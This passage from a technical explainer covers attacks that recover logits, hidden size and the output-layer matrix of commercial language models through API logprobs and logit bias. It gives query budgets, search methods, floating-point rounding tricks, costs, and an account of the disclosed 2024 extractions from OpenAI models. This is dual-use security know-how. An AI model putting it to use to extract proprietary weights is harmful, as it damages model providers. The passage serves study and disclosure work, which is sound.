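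z_x − zᵢ = y_x − yᵢ − (B − B′)

Each position follows a different text: the prompt, the prompt followed by x, the prompt followed by x twice, and so on. Each of these texts acts as a separate prompt, so a request for m tokens contributes to m columns of Q. The attacker repeats the request with other groups of four tokens until those m columns are complete.

The number of queries per logit falls to 1/(4m) and the number of tokens to (1 + m + Δ)/(4m), where Δ is the overhead. With an overhead of seven tokens and m = 10, the attacker needs 1/40 of a query and 0.45 tokens per logit. At m = 100 the attacker needs 0.27 tokens, close to the lower limit of 0.25. Longer answers therefore keep reducing the number of queries but soon stop saving much money. The saving also depends on the repeated contexts producing hidden vectors that point in sufficiently different directions. They evidently did when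 Carlini and colleagues used this version of the attack on OpenAI's models.

### Accuracy of the three methods

Carlini and colleagues compared the logits each method recovered with the true logits and counted how many bits agreed on average. They also recorded how many queries each method used, which can be higher than the number calculated from the formulas.

| Method | Logprobs returned | Queries per logit in theory | Queries per logit measured | Bits of precision |
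|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | top 5 | 0.20 × 5/4 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| K logits per query | top 5 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Bias of −1 or 0 | top 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |

The reference-token method uses the fewest queries per logit and is the most accurate. It recovers 23 bits of precision, which is nearly as good as reading the logits directly, since a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. The method that recovers K logits per query should have used a fifth fewer queries, but cancellation often forced the attackers to adjust the bias and query again. It used more than twice as many queries as the reference-token method and recovered half as many bits.

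Errors in the recovered logits can hide the drop in the singular values, which rounding the model's weights cannot do. If these errors are independent and have a typical size of s, the largest singular value of a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix of them is about 110s. For logits of around 10, an accuracy of 6.1 bits means errors of about 0.15, which produce false singular values of up to about 16. At 23 bits, the largest false singular value would be about 0.0001. An attacker limited to the top logprob may therefore have to repeat queries and average the answers. Carlini and colleagues expect this method to need more queries than the others to reach the same accuracy.

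All these figures assume that the same request always gets the same answer, which was not true of OpenAI's API.

### How many queries the attack needs

To recover W up to an invertible matrix, the attacker needs the logits of all v tokens for at least h prompts, or hv logits. The reference-token method provides K − 1 per query, so the budget is about

hv/(K − 1) queries for the whole layer

To find only the hidden size, the attacker can use slightly more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, and the budget falls to about

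h²/(K − 1) queries for the hidden size

Finlayson and colleagues give the same growth rates. Both budgets omit the one unbiased query per prompt, which adds very little. The table shows both budgets for two model sizes with K = 5.

| Goal | h = 2,048 and v = 50,000 | h = 4,096 and v = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One full output | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| Hidden size | 1.0 million | 4.2 million |
| Whole output layer | 25.6 million | 102.4 million |

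Doubling the hidden size doubles the number of queries needed to recover the output layer and quadruples the number needed to find the hidden size. A larger vocabulary increases only the number needed to recover the layer.

These are minimum figures, since the attacker needs somewhat more than h prompts and h tokens. With 1,000 extra of each, finding the smaller model's hidden size takes 2.3 million queries instead of 1.0 million. With 1,000 extra prompts, recovering its whole layer takes 38 million instead of 25.6 million. Forcing a repeated token divides the number of queries by m. At the measured rates, the less efficient methods would need more queries to recover the smaller model's layer, about 66 million with K logits per query and 102 million with only the top logprob.

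### Completing an output from h entries

Once the attacker has the output subspace, they need far fewer queries to get all the logits for a new prompt. These logits are a weighted sum of the h columns of the recovered matrix WG, and only the weights are unknown. The attacker measures enough logits to solve for the weights and then calculates the rest.

In the earlier example with four tokens and a hidden size of two, every logit vector had the form (a, b, −b, −a). Suppose the attacker finds that, for a new prompt, A's logprob is 2 above B's and 4 above C's. Then a − b = 2 and a + b = 4, so a = 3 and b = 1. The attacker can then work out without measuring it that D's logit is −3, 6 below A's.

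This took three tokens, although the hidden size h is two. Two logits would have been enough, but logprobs give only the differences between logits, and h differences require h + 1 logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues' system of h linear equations also uses h ratios between probabilities, so it requires h + 1 probabilities, not h as they write.

The attacker takes the h + 1 rows of WG that belong to the measured tokens and subtracts the reference token's row from the other h. This gives a system of h linear equations in the h weights. If the system has a unique solution, multiplying WG by that solution gives the whole logit vector, and the softmax turns it into probabilities. The attacker does not need to know G, because the weights are in the same coordinates as WG.

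With the reference-token method, each new output takes about h/(K − 1) queries instead of v/(K − 1). For h = 2,048, v = 50,000 and K = 5, this is 512 queries instead of 12,500. The reduction is by a factor of v/h, which is about 24 here and about 100 for Pythia-70M, which has a hidden size of 512. For a model with h = 4,096 and v = 100,000, Finlayson and colleagues estimate about 800 calls. Their figure assumes K logits per call, and the reference-token method would need 1,024 calls.

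The attacker must first recover the subspace, which takes about h full outputs. The shortcut therefore saves money only for someone who wants more than h outputs or who gets the subspace from somebody else. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could recover the subspace once and share it with any number of users.

If the rows of W for the chosen tokens are nearly linearly dependent, small errors in the logprobs become large errors in the solution. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, probably ran into this problem when they used the first h tokens of the vocabulary. They got better results with h + 100 tokens chosen at random. An attacker who knows the subspace can also fit the extra measurements by least squares, which reduces the effect of errors in any one of them.

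Nazir and colleagues did not need to know the subspace, because the h differences are a fixed linear function of the hidden vector and so contain everything that the full output does, provided that the chosen tokens are independent enough. To test this, they trained models to guess a hidden prompt from a single output of the target model. For Llama 2, a model given the compact version of the output recovered 27.0% of the prompts exactly, compared with 26.6% for an earlier method that used the logprobs of the whole vocabulary. By their estimate, the compact version would take about 4,600 logprobs from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of 100,277, so 21 compact outputs would take fewer logprobs than one full output.

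## APIs that return only the chosen token

An API may return no logprobs but still accept a logit bias. At temperature zero, each query returns the token whose logit plus bias is highest. Repeated queries with different biases can recover how far each token's logit is below that of the most likely token. If a token needs a bias of just over 4 to beat the most likely token, its logit must be 4 lower. The known attacks differ mainly in how many queries they need to find these gaps.

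### Binary search on one token's bias

The simplest attack, which appears in both *Language Model Inversion* and the work of Carlini and colleagues, handles one token at a time. The attacker finds the most likely token, R, as before, then adds a bias to another token and checks which of the two the API returns. If it returns the biased token, that token's gap below R is at most the bias; otherwise, the gap is at least the bias. The attacker then sets the bias to the midpoint of the remaining range and repeats.

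In the earlier example, the logit of "Paris" was 4 above that of "located" and 9 above that of "banana". Suppose the attacker knows only that both gaps are between 0 and 10. The search for "located" goes like this:

| Bias on "located" | Token returned | Possible gap below "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | located | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | Paris | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | Paris | 3.75 to 5 |
| 4.375 | located | 3.75 to 4.375 |

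Four more queries would place the gap for "banana" between 8.75 and 9.375. Each query halves the range, so narrowing a range of width B to a width of ε takes log₂(B/ε) queries per token. An attacker can run the searches for different tokens in parallel, which saves time but not queries.

The search fails for a token whose gap is larger than the maximum bias. Carlini and colleagues note that subtracting the maximum bias from the leading tokens would nearly double the largest gap the search can measure. They did not need to do this because, with the prompts they used, every token's gap was within the maximum bias in most models.

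If the API also returns the top token's logprob, subtracting the gap from it gives the other token's logprob. Nazir and colleagues describe this combination, though they print a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The method works even if the API reports logprobs without the bias, as long as the bias still affects which token it chooses. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, still assume that users can get any token's logprob by using a logit bias.

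### Narrowing many ranges with one answer

A search on a single token has only two possible outcomes, so each answer provides at most one bit of information. Carlini and colleagues get more from each answer by biasing many tokens at once. If token k comes back, then for every other token j

z_k + b_k ≥ z_j + b_j

where b is the bias on each token. The attacker keeps a range of possible gaps for every token and sets each bias to the middle of that token's range. This is the same example with both tokens biased in every query:

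| Biases on "located" and "banana" | Token returned | Gap for "located" | Gap for "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | located | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| 2.5 and 5 | Paris | 2.5 to 5 | 5 to 10 |
| 3.75 and 7.5 | Paris | 3.75 to 5 | 7.5 to 10 |
| 4.375 and 8.75 | located | 3.75 to 4.375 | 8.125 to 10 |

When the API returns "Paris", the lower limits for both tokens rise. From the fourth answer, the attacker learns that the gap for "located" is at most 4.375 and that "banana" is at least 4.375 below "located". Since "located" is at least 3.75 below "Paris", "banana" must be at least 8.125 below "Paris". After four queries, the attacker knows the gap for "located" as precisely as before and has also narrowed the gap for "banana" to a range of less than 2.

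With hundreds of tokens, the attacker has to combine many such comparisons. Each one limits the difference between two logits, so Carlini and colleagues treat the tokens as points on a map and the limits as the lengths of one-way roads between them. The tightest limit on a token's gap is the length of the shortest route. For 300 tokens, they expect this calculation to take no longer than waiting for the API's answer. The attacker covers a larger vocabulary in batches.

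### Giving every token a chance to win

Midpoint biases work badly when many tokens are biased together. If a gap is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, a token with a midpoint bias has an even chance of scoring higher than R. The API then returns R a quarter of the time with two biased tokens but almost never with 300, so the attacker loses the answer that raises all the lower limits at once. The API also returns tokens with wide ranges more often than tokens with narrow ranges, so the attacker learns too little about the narrow ones.

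Carlini and colleagues therefore lower the biases until R has the same chance of winning as it would in a fair draw. Let N be the number of biased tokens and c the chance that any one of them loses to R. R wins if all N lose, which has probability cᴺ. Setting this equal to 1/(N + 1) gives

c = (N + 1)^(−1/N)

A token loses to R with probability c if the attacker chooses its bias as follows:

bias = smallest possible gap + (1 − c) × (width of the range)

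For two tokens, c is about 0.58, so the first biases in the example would be 4.2 instead of 5. For 300 tokens, c is about 0.98, and each bias is 1.9% of the way up its range. Every token has the same chance of winning if all the ranges are equally wide, and roughly the same chance if they aren't.

Carlini and colleagues measured all three methods:

| Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
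|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many tokens, midpoint biases | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Many tokens, balanced biases | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The balanced method uses the fewest queries and is the most precise. It achieves 18 bits of precision, compared with 6.1 bits for the attack that used the top logprob and a bias of −1, though that attack needed only one query per logit. For logits of around 10, 18 bits correspond to errors of about 0.00004. In a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix, such errors would produce false singular values of up to about 0.004, compared with about 7 for the one-token search.

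### The minimum number of queries

Carlini and colleagues also calculated how much a better attack could save. A query with N biased tokens can return any of those tokens or R, so one answer carries at most about log₂ N bits. Finding a logit to within ε in a range of width B means picking one of B/ε possible values, which takes log₂(B/ε) bits. No attack can therefore use fewer than

log₂(B/ε) / log₂ N queries per logit

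For B = 100 and N = 300, each answer carries at most 8.2 bits, and the minimum is about 0.81 + 0.12 log₂(1/ε). If the API let users bias all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary, each answer could carry up to 16.6 bits, and the minimum would be about half as large.

If 18 bits of precision means an error of 2⁻¹⁸, the minimum is 3.0 queries per logit, and the balanced method's 3.7 is about a quarter higher. If the 18 bits are relative to logits of around 10, the permitted error is larger and the minimum falls to 2.6. Carlini and colleagues say the balanced method uses about one more query per logit than the minimum.

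The calculation assumes that the logits are independent and that each is equally likely to be anywhere in the range of 100. Carlini and colleagues call this unrealistic, since most real logits probably cluster around a central value. An attacker who knew how they cluster would have less to learn about each logit. If the logits followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, each would take 3.6 fewer bits, which would lower the minimum by about 0.4 queries. A provider therefore can't treat the published figure as a guaranteed minimum.

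### The cost of recovering a whole layer

A model with h = 4,096 and v = 100,000 requires about 410 million logits. This table compares the balanced method with the reference-token method from the previous section:

| Goal | Chosen token only | Five logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| One full output | 370,000 queries | 25,000 queries |
| Hidden size | 62 million | 4.2 million |
| Whole output layer | 1.5 billion | 102 million |

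Hiding the logprobs therefore makes the attack about 15 times longer. The price can rise by more, because the attacker can no longer save money by forcing the model to repeat a token. They learn nothing from a token they already knew the model would return. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the balanced method would use about 33 tokens per logit, compared with 0.27 for the reference-token method with 100 forced repetitions.

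Finlayson and colleagues (2024) estimate a much lower figure for binary search, 800,000 calls per output for a vocabulary of 100,000, a maximum bias of 100 and a precision of 10⁻⁶. Their formula, v log(B/ε), is correct, but the figure comes from a base-10 logarithm, which gives 8 steps per token. Binary search halves the range at each step, so it needs about 27 steps per token, or 2.7 million calls per output. The same correction raises their estimated price for recovering the output subspace from $16,384 to about $55,000. The balanced method would still need less than half of the original 800,000 calls, though at a somewhat lower precision.

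### A complete extraction from a small model

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, carried out the whole attack on TinyStories-260K, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64. They ran it on their own server, which returned only tokens. They used binary search on one token at a time, which took 27 answers per token, or about 14,000 per prompt. With 96 prompts, the total was about 1.4 million answers.

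When repeated with three sets of random prompts, the attack found the correct hidden size each time. In each set, 64 prompts were too few and 72 were enough. After alignment, the recovered matrix differed from the real one by at most four parts in a million.

They also recovered the average row of the output matrix, which cannot be found from probabilities. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit never changes which token is chosen. But computers round, and the gaps between the 32-bit numbers they can store double at each power of two.

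Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker adds a bias of 2 to the first and slightly more than 4 to the second. The exact sums are 32 and slightly more than 32. The computer rounds the second sum down to 32, so the tokens tie, and the API returns the first if the software favours it in ties. If both logits are 0.125 lower, the sums fall below 32, where the computer can store numbers that are closer together. The second sum then stays slightly larger, and the API returns the second token. The API returns different tokens in the two cases even though the probabilities before the bias are the same.

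Chen and Gong used answers like these to work out the actual value of one logit per prompt, which gave them the constant that probabilities leave unknown. This took about 260 more answers per prompt. They then used the constants for all the prompts to calculate the missing average row, which gave them the full output matrix up to multiplication by an invertible matrix.

Chen and Gong also recovered individual logits from Qwen3-0.6B on three widely used programs for running language models. On each program, they recovered a logit exactly for all 128 prompts, using about 118 queries per prompt on average.

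Rounding reveals the exact value only if the model's logits are bit-for-bit identical across queries. When Chen and Gong changed the number of inputs the computer processed together, the logits of two Pythia models moved by up to five of the smallest possible steps. In 15 of 16 cases, this changed the values they recovered. Ordinary binary search tolerates changes this small, but it can't narrow a range below the size of any random variation in the logits, such as the variation in OpenAI's API.

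### Estimating probabilities from sampled text

Without a logit bias, an attacker sampling at temperature zero gets the same token every time they repeat a prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most 17 bits of information, far too little to determine the thousands of numbers in the hidden vector.

At higher temperatures, the API picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attacker can repeat the prompt and count how often each token appears. If a token has probability p, estimating its logprob with a typical error of s takes about

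1 / (p·s²) samples

For an error of 0.1, the token has to appear about 100 times. That takes about 6,600 samples for "located" (probability 1.5%) and about a million for "banana" (1 in 10,000). A token with a probability of one in a billion would take 100 billion samples, whereas binary search reaches the same precision in about ten queries.

Each sample helps estimate the probability of every token, so the number of samples needed depends on the rarest token the attacker needs. To find the hidden size h, they need logits for more than h tokens, and the tokens have to be the same for every prompt. Most of them will be very unlikely after any given prompt. An error of 0.1 is also too large for many models, since it could produce false singular values of up to about 11.

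*Language Model Inversion* compared binary search with sampling on a simulated API for Llama 2. Binary search needed fewer queries to produce probabilities useful for guessing prompts. The paper attributes this to the information in very unlikely words, which almost never appear in sampled text.

Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more common. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted temperature setting could reveal logits, but they did not test this. At a temperature of 10, a gap of 20 between two logits shrinks to 2, and most tokens appear reasonably often. But recovering the original gap means multiplying the measured gap by 10, which also multiplies its error by 10. Estimating the original logits with an error of 0.1 therefore requires each token to appear about 10,000 times. For 100,000 tokens, that is roughly a billion samples per output.

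### Top-K logprobs without a bias

An API that returns K logprobs but accepts no bias gives exact values only for the K most likely tokens. Different prompts have different likely tokens, but an attacker still can't recover the matrix by combining many prompts if K is small. Each prompt adds h unknowns, the entries of its hidden vector, while K logprobs give only K − 1 differences between logits. The equations can therefore outnumber the unknowns only if K is greater than h + 1. The attacker also learns that every other logit is lower than the returned ones, but this gives only upper bounds.

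*The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) describes a way to approximate the rest of the distribution by keeping the top K logits and fitting a simple curve to the others in order of rank. With K = 500, the approximation misplaced an average of 2.4% to 3.7% of the probability in four open models. However, the curve gives only the approximate size of, for example, the 600th-largest logit and doesn't identify the token it belongs to, so an attacker can't use it to fill in the missing logits.

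A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found none that recovers an output matrix from a few top logprobs alone or from sampled text alone.

### Rankings from banned tokens

The closest result uses token rankings. Finlayson and colleagues (2026) point out that an API reveals these rankings if it lets users ban tokens. The attacker records the most likely token, bans it, repeats the prompt to get the second most likely, and continues down the ranking. Ranking all v tokens takes v queries.

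Tokens whose logits rise and fall together across prompts tend to move up and down the rankings together. The attacker can therefore put the rankings in a matrix in place of the logits, centre them and apply the SVD as before. The theory assumes that the hidden vectors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, that every token's logit varies by about the same amount across prompts, and that the logits of different tokens are only weakly correlated. Finlayson and colleagues checked the first two assumptions on real hidden vectors and found that the first was only roughly true and the second held well for most tokens.

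On Pythia-70M, the singular values dropped at the hidden size, and the recovered matrix became more accurate as rankings were added. The improvement was slow, and the paper estimates that a near-perfect copy would take an exponential number of rankings, if it is possible at all. One test used 65,536 rankings, which would take 3.3 billion queries to collect by banning tokens, for a model with only 70 million parameters.

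Partial rankings are much less useful. Finlayson and colleagues had to use roughly the top 16,000 tokens or more before the recovered matrix was closer to the real one than the matrix of a sister model trained on similar data. If an API limited bans to 300 tokens, as OpenAI did with logit biases, an attacker could rank only the top 301.

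## The extractions from OpenAI's models in early 2024

After working on open models, both groups studied models that OpenAI sold access to. In March 2024, OpenAI changed the API settings they had relied on, so neither study can be repeated in the same way today. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission and could check their answers with the company, while Finlayson and colleagues had to interpret a messier measurement without confirmation.

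### Permission and disclosure

Carlini and colleagues had a working attack in November 2023. In December they told every company whose service they knew was vulnerable, and several others whose services might be vulnerable to a variant of the attack. They then waited 90 days, the time security researchers customarily allow for repairs. Google changed its API after that, OpenAI followed on March 3, and the group published its paper later that month.

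OpenAI agreed in advance to the tests, which included extracting the whole output layer from two older models. Nine of the paper's fourteen authors listed their affiliation as Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and one listed OpenAI. The paper also describes GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but reports no extraction from either.

### What the attack recovered from five models

The tests covered five models that OpenAI offered on January 1, 2024. Ada and babbage were small models from the GPT-3 family, and babbage-002 was their replacement. The other two were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text, and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which holds a conversation. Carlini and colleagues used the reference-token method, with the model forced to repeat a token, and obtained these results:

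| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole matrix | Error in W after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 5·10⁻⁴ |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 7·10⁻⁴ |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not extracted |

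"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports extracting the whole output-layer matrix only from ada and babbage. For the other three models, the researchers recovered only the hidden size, to keep the weights secure, and estimated the cost of extracting the full matrix.

The paper's abstract gives a price of under $2,000 for recovering the output matrix of "gpt-3.5-turbo". That estimate is for the instruct version. The chat version would have cost four times as much, probably because every chat request has an overhead of seven tokens.

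The errors for ada and babbage are about the same as those for the two GPT-2 models, which have nearly the same architecture. The paper's introduction gives the error as a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴, but the results table gives the root mean squared error, as it does for the open models.

Until then, outsiders had estimated the sizes of OpenAI's models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose sizes were public. The attack directly measured one dimension of the network, its width. It showed that babbage-002 is a quarter narrower than babbage, one of the two models it replaced, a difference that would have been hard to guess.

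### Checking the queries and the prices

The budget formulas from the reference-token method give a minimum of h²/4 queries to find a model's hidden size and hv/4 to recover its whole output layer. This table compares these minimums with the published counts, which are all upper limits. The minimums are based on assumed vocabularies of 50,000 tokens for ada and babbage and 100,000 for babbage-002.

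| Model | Hidden size: minimum | Hidden size: published | Whole layer: minimum | Whole layer: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.26 million | under 2 million | 12.8 million | under 20 million |
| babbage | 1.0 million | under 4 million | 25.6 million | under 40 million |
| babbage-002 | 0.6 million | under 4 million | 38.4 million | under 4 million |

All the published limits are above the minimum except the one for the whole layer of babbage-002, which is about ten times too low. That limit, 4 million requests, is probably a misprint for 40 million, which would fit the formula. A misprint would also explain why the estimated price is the same as for babbage, whose limit is 40 million. Forcing the model to repeat a token could have brought the number of requests below 4 million, but it would have done the same for ada and babbage, whose limits are not too low.

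The prices suggest that the attackers relied heavily on repetition. OpenAI charged $0.40 per million tokens for models of ada's size and $0.50 for models of babbage's. Without repetition, each logit takes at least half a token, so extracting the two layers would have cost at least $10 and $26. With very long repetitions, each logit takes close to a quarter of a token, which lowers the costs to about $5 and $13. The published costs of $4 and $12 are slightly lower still, perhaps because of rounding. If the attackers did use long repetitions, they made far fewer requests than the published limits.

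The limits for the hidden size are several times the minimum, but an attacker doesn't know it in advance and has to collect enough data for the largest value they consider possible. Two million queries yield 8 million logits, enough to cover about 2,800 tokens for each of 2,800 prompts, whereas finding ada's hidden size required only slightly more than 1,024 of each.

For both GPT-3.5 models, the published limits are 40 million queries to find the hidden size and 400 million to recover the whole layer. Forty million queries would be enough to detect a hidden size of up to about 12,600, so the limit hardly narrows down the unpublished number. The hidden size can't be reliably inferred from the prices either. In theory, recovering the whole layer should cost v/h times as much as finding the hidden size, where v is the vocabulary size and h is the hidden size. A price ratio of 10 and a vocabulary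 of 100,000 would then imply h = 10,000, but the same calculation for ada, with a price ratio of 4, gives 12,500 instead of the correct 1,024.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what stayed secret

OpenAI told the researchers that all five hidden sizes were exactly right. The researchers also needed OpenAI's cooperation to measure the errors in the matrices, because only OpenAI had the true W.

Carlini and colleagues published the first three sizes because, they argued, the models were deprecated and disclosure could do no harm. Ada and babbage were indeed deprecated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set January 4, 2024 as their last day, three days after the date the list of tested models refers to. But the same announcement names babbage-002 as the replacement for both, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* does not schedule fine-tuned versions of babbage-002 for shutdown until October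 23, 2026. A better reason to publish its size may be that it was a small model of little commercial importance.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was a current product, and OpenAI asked the group not to publish the model's hidden size. The researchers agreed, and they deleted all the data from the attack after OpenAI had confirmed their results. Deleting the data protected the weights, but nobody can now reanalyse the measurements. For example, the group's test for the type of normalisation covers ada and babbage but not GPT-3.5, because the group had already deleted that model's logprobs.

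### An API that gives several answers to the same question

From February 1 to 19, 2024, while Carlini's group was waiting to publish, Finlayson and colleagues ran their own attack on a newer version of the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. They soon found that the same request did not always return the same logprobs. This is a serious problem for an attack that assembles each output vector from thousands of requests, because if the logits come from slightly different calculations, the vector no longer lies exactly in the output subspace.

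They assumed that the API chose at random among n slightly different outputs for each prompt, perhaps because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware. If the copies have the same weights, their outputs all lie in the same subspace apart from rounding, so the attacker can use any copy. To avoid mixing outputs from different copies, the attacker has to know which copy produced each answer.

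The two most likely tokens provide a label. As long as the attacker biases neither of them, the difference between their logprobs stays the same, whatever the bias on other tokens:

log p_R − log p_S = y_R − y_S

Here R and S are the two tokens, p stands for their probabilities without bias, and y for their logprobs in the biased answer. Each copy has a slightly different value for this difference.

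In the earlier example with K = 3, "Paris" and "the" are the two most likely tokens, with logits of 6 and 4. Suppose a second copy of the model gives "the" a logit of 3.997. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to one other token at a time:

| Biased token | Logprob of "Paris" | Logprob of "the" | Difference | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| located | −6.003 | −8.003 | 2.000 | first |
| banana | −1.366 | −3.369 | 2.003 | second |
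| banana (repeated) | −1.367 | −3.367 | 2.000 | first |

The second answer belongs to a different output, so the attacker sets it aside and repeats the request until the first copy replies.

The method takes up two of the K places in each answer, one more than before, and on average only one answer in n comes from the desired copy. A full output therefore takes about

nv/(K − 2) queries

With n = 4, K = 5 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes 133,000 queries instead of 25,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering the whole output subspace would cost $2,724, compared with $512 for an API that always gives the same answer to the same query. The label fails if two copies happen to agree on the difference to within the API's rounding, because the attacker will then mix their answers without noticing.

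Carlini and colleagues do not seem to have had this problem. Finlayson's group suggested that Carlini's group might have had access to a more stable version of the API.

### Does a drop at 4,600 mean a hidden size of 4,096?

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs. At the rates above, 6,000 complete outputs would have taken 800 million queries, or almost 500 per second for 19 days, and cost about $4,000. The abstract gives a cost of under $1,000, so the outputs probably covered only part of the vocabulary. Partial outputs are enough to find the hidden size. If each output had covered 6,000 tokens, the attack would have taken 48 million queries and cost about $240.

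The singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the hidden size was most likely 4,096, for two reasons. Designers usually choose a power of two or a sum of powers of two, which in this region suggests 4,096 or 4,608 (4,096 + 512). Errors in the data can also add dimensions but not remove them, so the measured number was probably too high. If 504 of the outputs were corrupted, each could add one dimension, and a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would appear to have one of 4,600.

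The argument is possible but weak. It requires more than 8% of the outputs to be corrupted, and the paper offers no independent evidence that they were. The number 504 is just the difference between 4,600 and 4,096. The paper also reports only one drop in the singular values. Corrupted outputs should produce two, the first at 4,096 and the second after the extra 504, unless their errors were at least as large as the model's weakest real directions.

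The preference for powers of two doesn't help much either. Babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656. Every whole number is a sum of powers of two, so that part of the rule excludes nothing unless one limits the number of terms. It is more useful to note that the hidden sizes of the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, and of the three OpenAI models in the first table, are all multiples of 64. The only multiple of 64 between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608.

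A hidden size of 4,608 would therefore explain the measurement with few or no corrupted outputs. Finlayson and colleagues thought this value less likely than 4,096, but the published evidence seems to support it at least as well.

The true hidden size could also be larger than the measured number, which they treat as a strict upper limit. The attack on GPT-2 Small missed the 11 weakest dimensions, only 1.4% of the total, and it could miss more if an API's answers vary. But for GPT-3.5 Turbo to have had a hidden size of 5,120, for example, the attack would have had to miss at least 9% of the dimensions.

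### From the hidden size to the number of parameters

Finlayson and colleagues then guessed that the model had about 7 billion parameters. Most known transformers with a hidden size of 4,096 have about that many, and a model with far more or far fewer would be unusually deep or shallow for its width.

The hidden size alone does not determine the number of parameters, because the attack reveals nothing about the number of layers. A commentary on the paper, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, uses a rough formula:

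parameters ≈ 10 × number of layers × h²

For Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, the formula gives 5.4 billion, which is somewhat too low. Because h is squared, an error in the hidden size affects the result more. If the true hidden size is 4,608 instead of 4,096, the estimate rises by 27% for the same number of layers, from 7 billion to almost 9 billion, and by more if the network is also deeper.

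A more serious difficulty, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, is that GPT-3.5 Turbo might be a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many alternative blocks of weights (the experts) in its layers and uses only a few of them for each token. Its total number of parameters can therefore be many times the number active for each token, while the hidden vector stays the same length. So even if the hidden vector does have length 4,096, 7 billion is at best a guess about the number of active parameters.

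An earlier, rival figure of 20 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 Turbo deserves little weight. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* reported that the figure appeared in a Microsoft paper on code models. The Microsoft researchers later withdrew their paper and explained that they had taken the number from a magazine article and could not verify it. Under the rough formula, an ordinary model with a hidden size of 4,096 would need about 119 layers to reach 20 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as Llama 2 7B has.

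Later evidence about GPT-3.5 Turbo's size is indirect. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they know, on the theory that facts take up space in the weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.622, between GPT-4o mini at 0.554 and GPT-4o at 0.654. The paper lists no known size for any of the three, so the ranking doesn't translate directly into a number of parameters. Stored knowledge should also depend on all of a model's parameters, including experts that are inactive for a given token, so a model with few active parameters could still score well. A non-exhaustive search found no statement from OpenAI about GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size or number of parameters.

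### What each study can establish

OpenAI confirmed that all five answers were exact, which is strong evidence that the attack works on commercial models as well as open ones. Readers have to take some of this on trust, because the data no longer exist and two of the five numbers are secret. But the researchers and OpenAI had different interests, and OpenAI changed its API in response, which it had little reason to do if the attack had failed.

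Finlayson and colleagues published their estimate and the singular values behind it, so readers can judge the inference, but they could not check whether it was right. Their study is better evidence about who could carry out the attack, since they were a university group that found the same weakness independently and used it on a current product before OpenAI had closed it. Carlini and colleagues cite the independent discovery as a reason for publishing, because people with worse intentions could have found the weakness too.

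The confirmed results don't establish whether GPT-3.5 Turbo had a hidden size of 4,096. They concern the instruct and 1106 versions, whereas Finlayson's group measured version 0125, and OpenAI may have changed the architecture in between. The exact results do show that the method could measure closely related models without an error of 500 dimensions. Either the varying answers corrupted much of the data from February 2024, or the hidden size was close to 4,600. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing the number. Outsiders will have no model left to measure after October 23, 2026, when OpenAI also plans to shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0125.

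## Narrowing the answer to a rotation in small models

The matrices that Carlini's group extracted from ada and babbage still contained an unknown factor, the invertible h-by-h matrix G. In an appendix, the group describes a way to narrow G down to a rotation, which would reveal the lengths of W's rows and the angles between them. They did not use it on any production model, and the published tests all involve small models, because the computation required grows steeply with the hidden size.

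For LLaMA-7B, narrowing the answer to a rotation would halve the number of unknowns to 8.4 million, and the logits would determine about 94% of the matrix's degrees of freedom instead of 87%.

### Why no attacker can recover the exact matrix

A rotation here is a matrix S whose transpose Sᵀ is also its inverse. It can change a vector's direction but not its length. Mathematicians call such matrices orthogonal, and they include mirror images.

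The substitution described earlier, which replaces W by WS and adjusts the other layers to compensate, still works with RMSNorm if S is a rotation. Every hidden vector x then becomes Sᵀx. RMSNorm divides a vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length, which the rotation has not changed. If n stands for this division,

n(Sᵀx) = Sᵀn(x)

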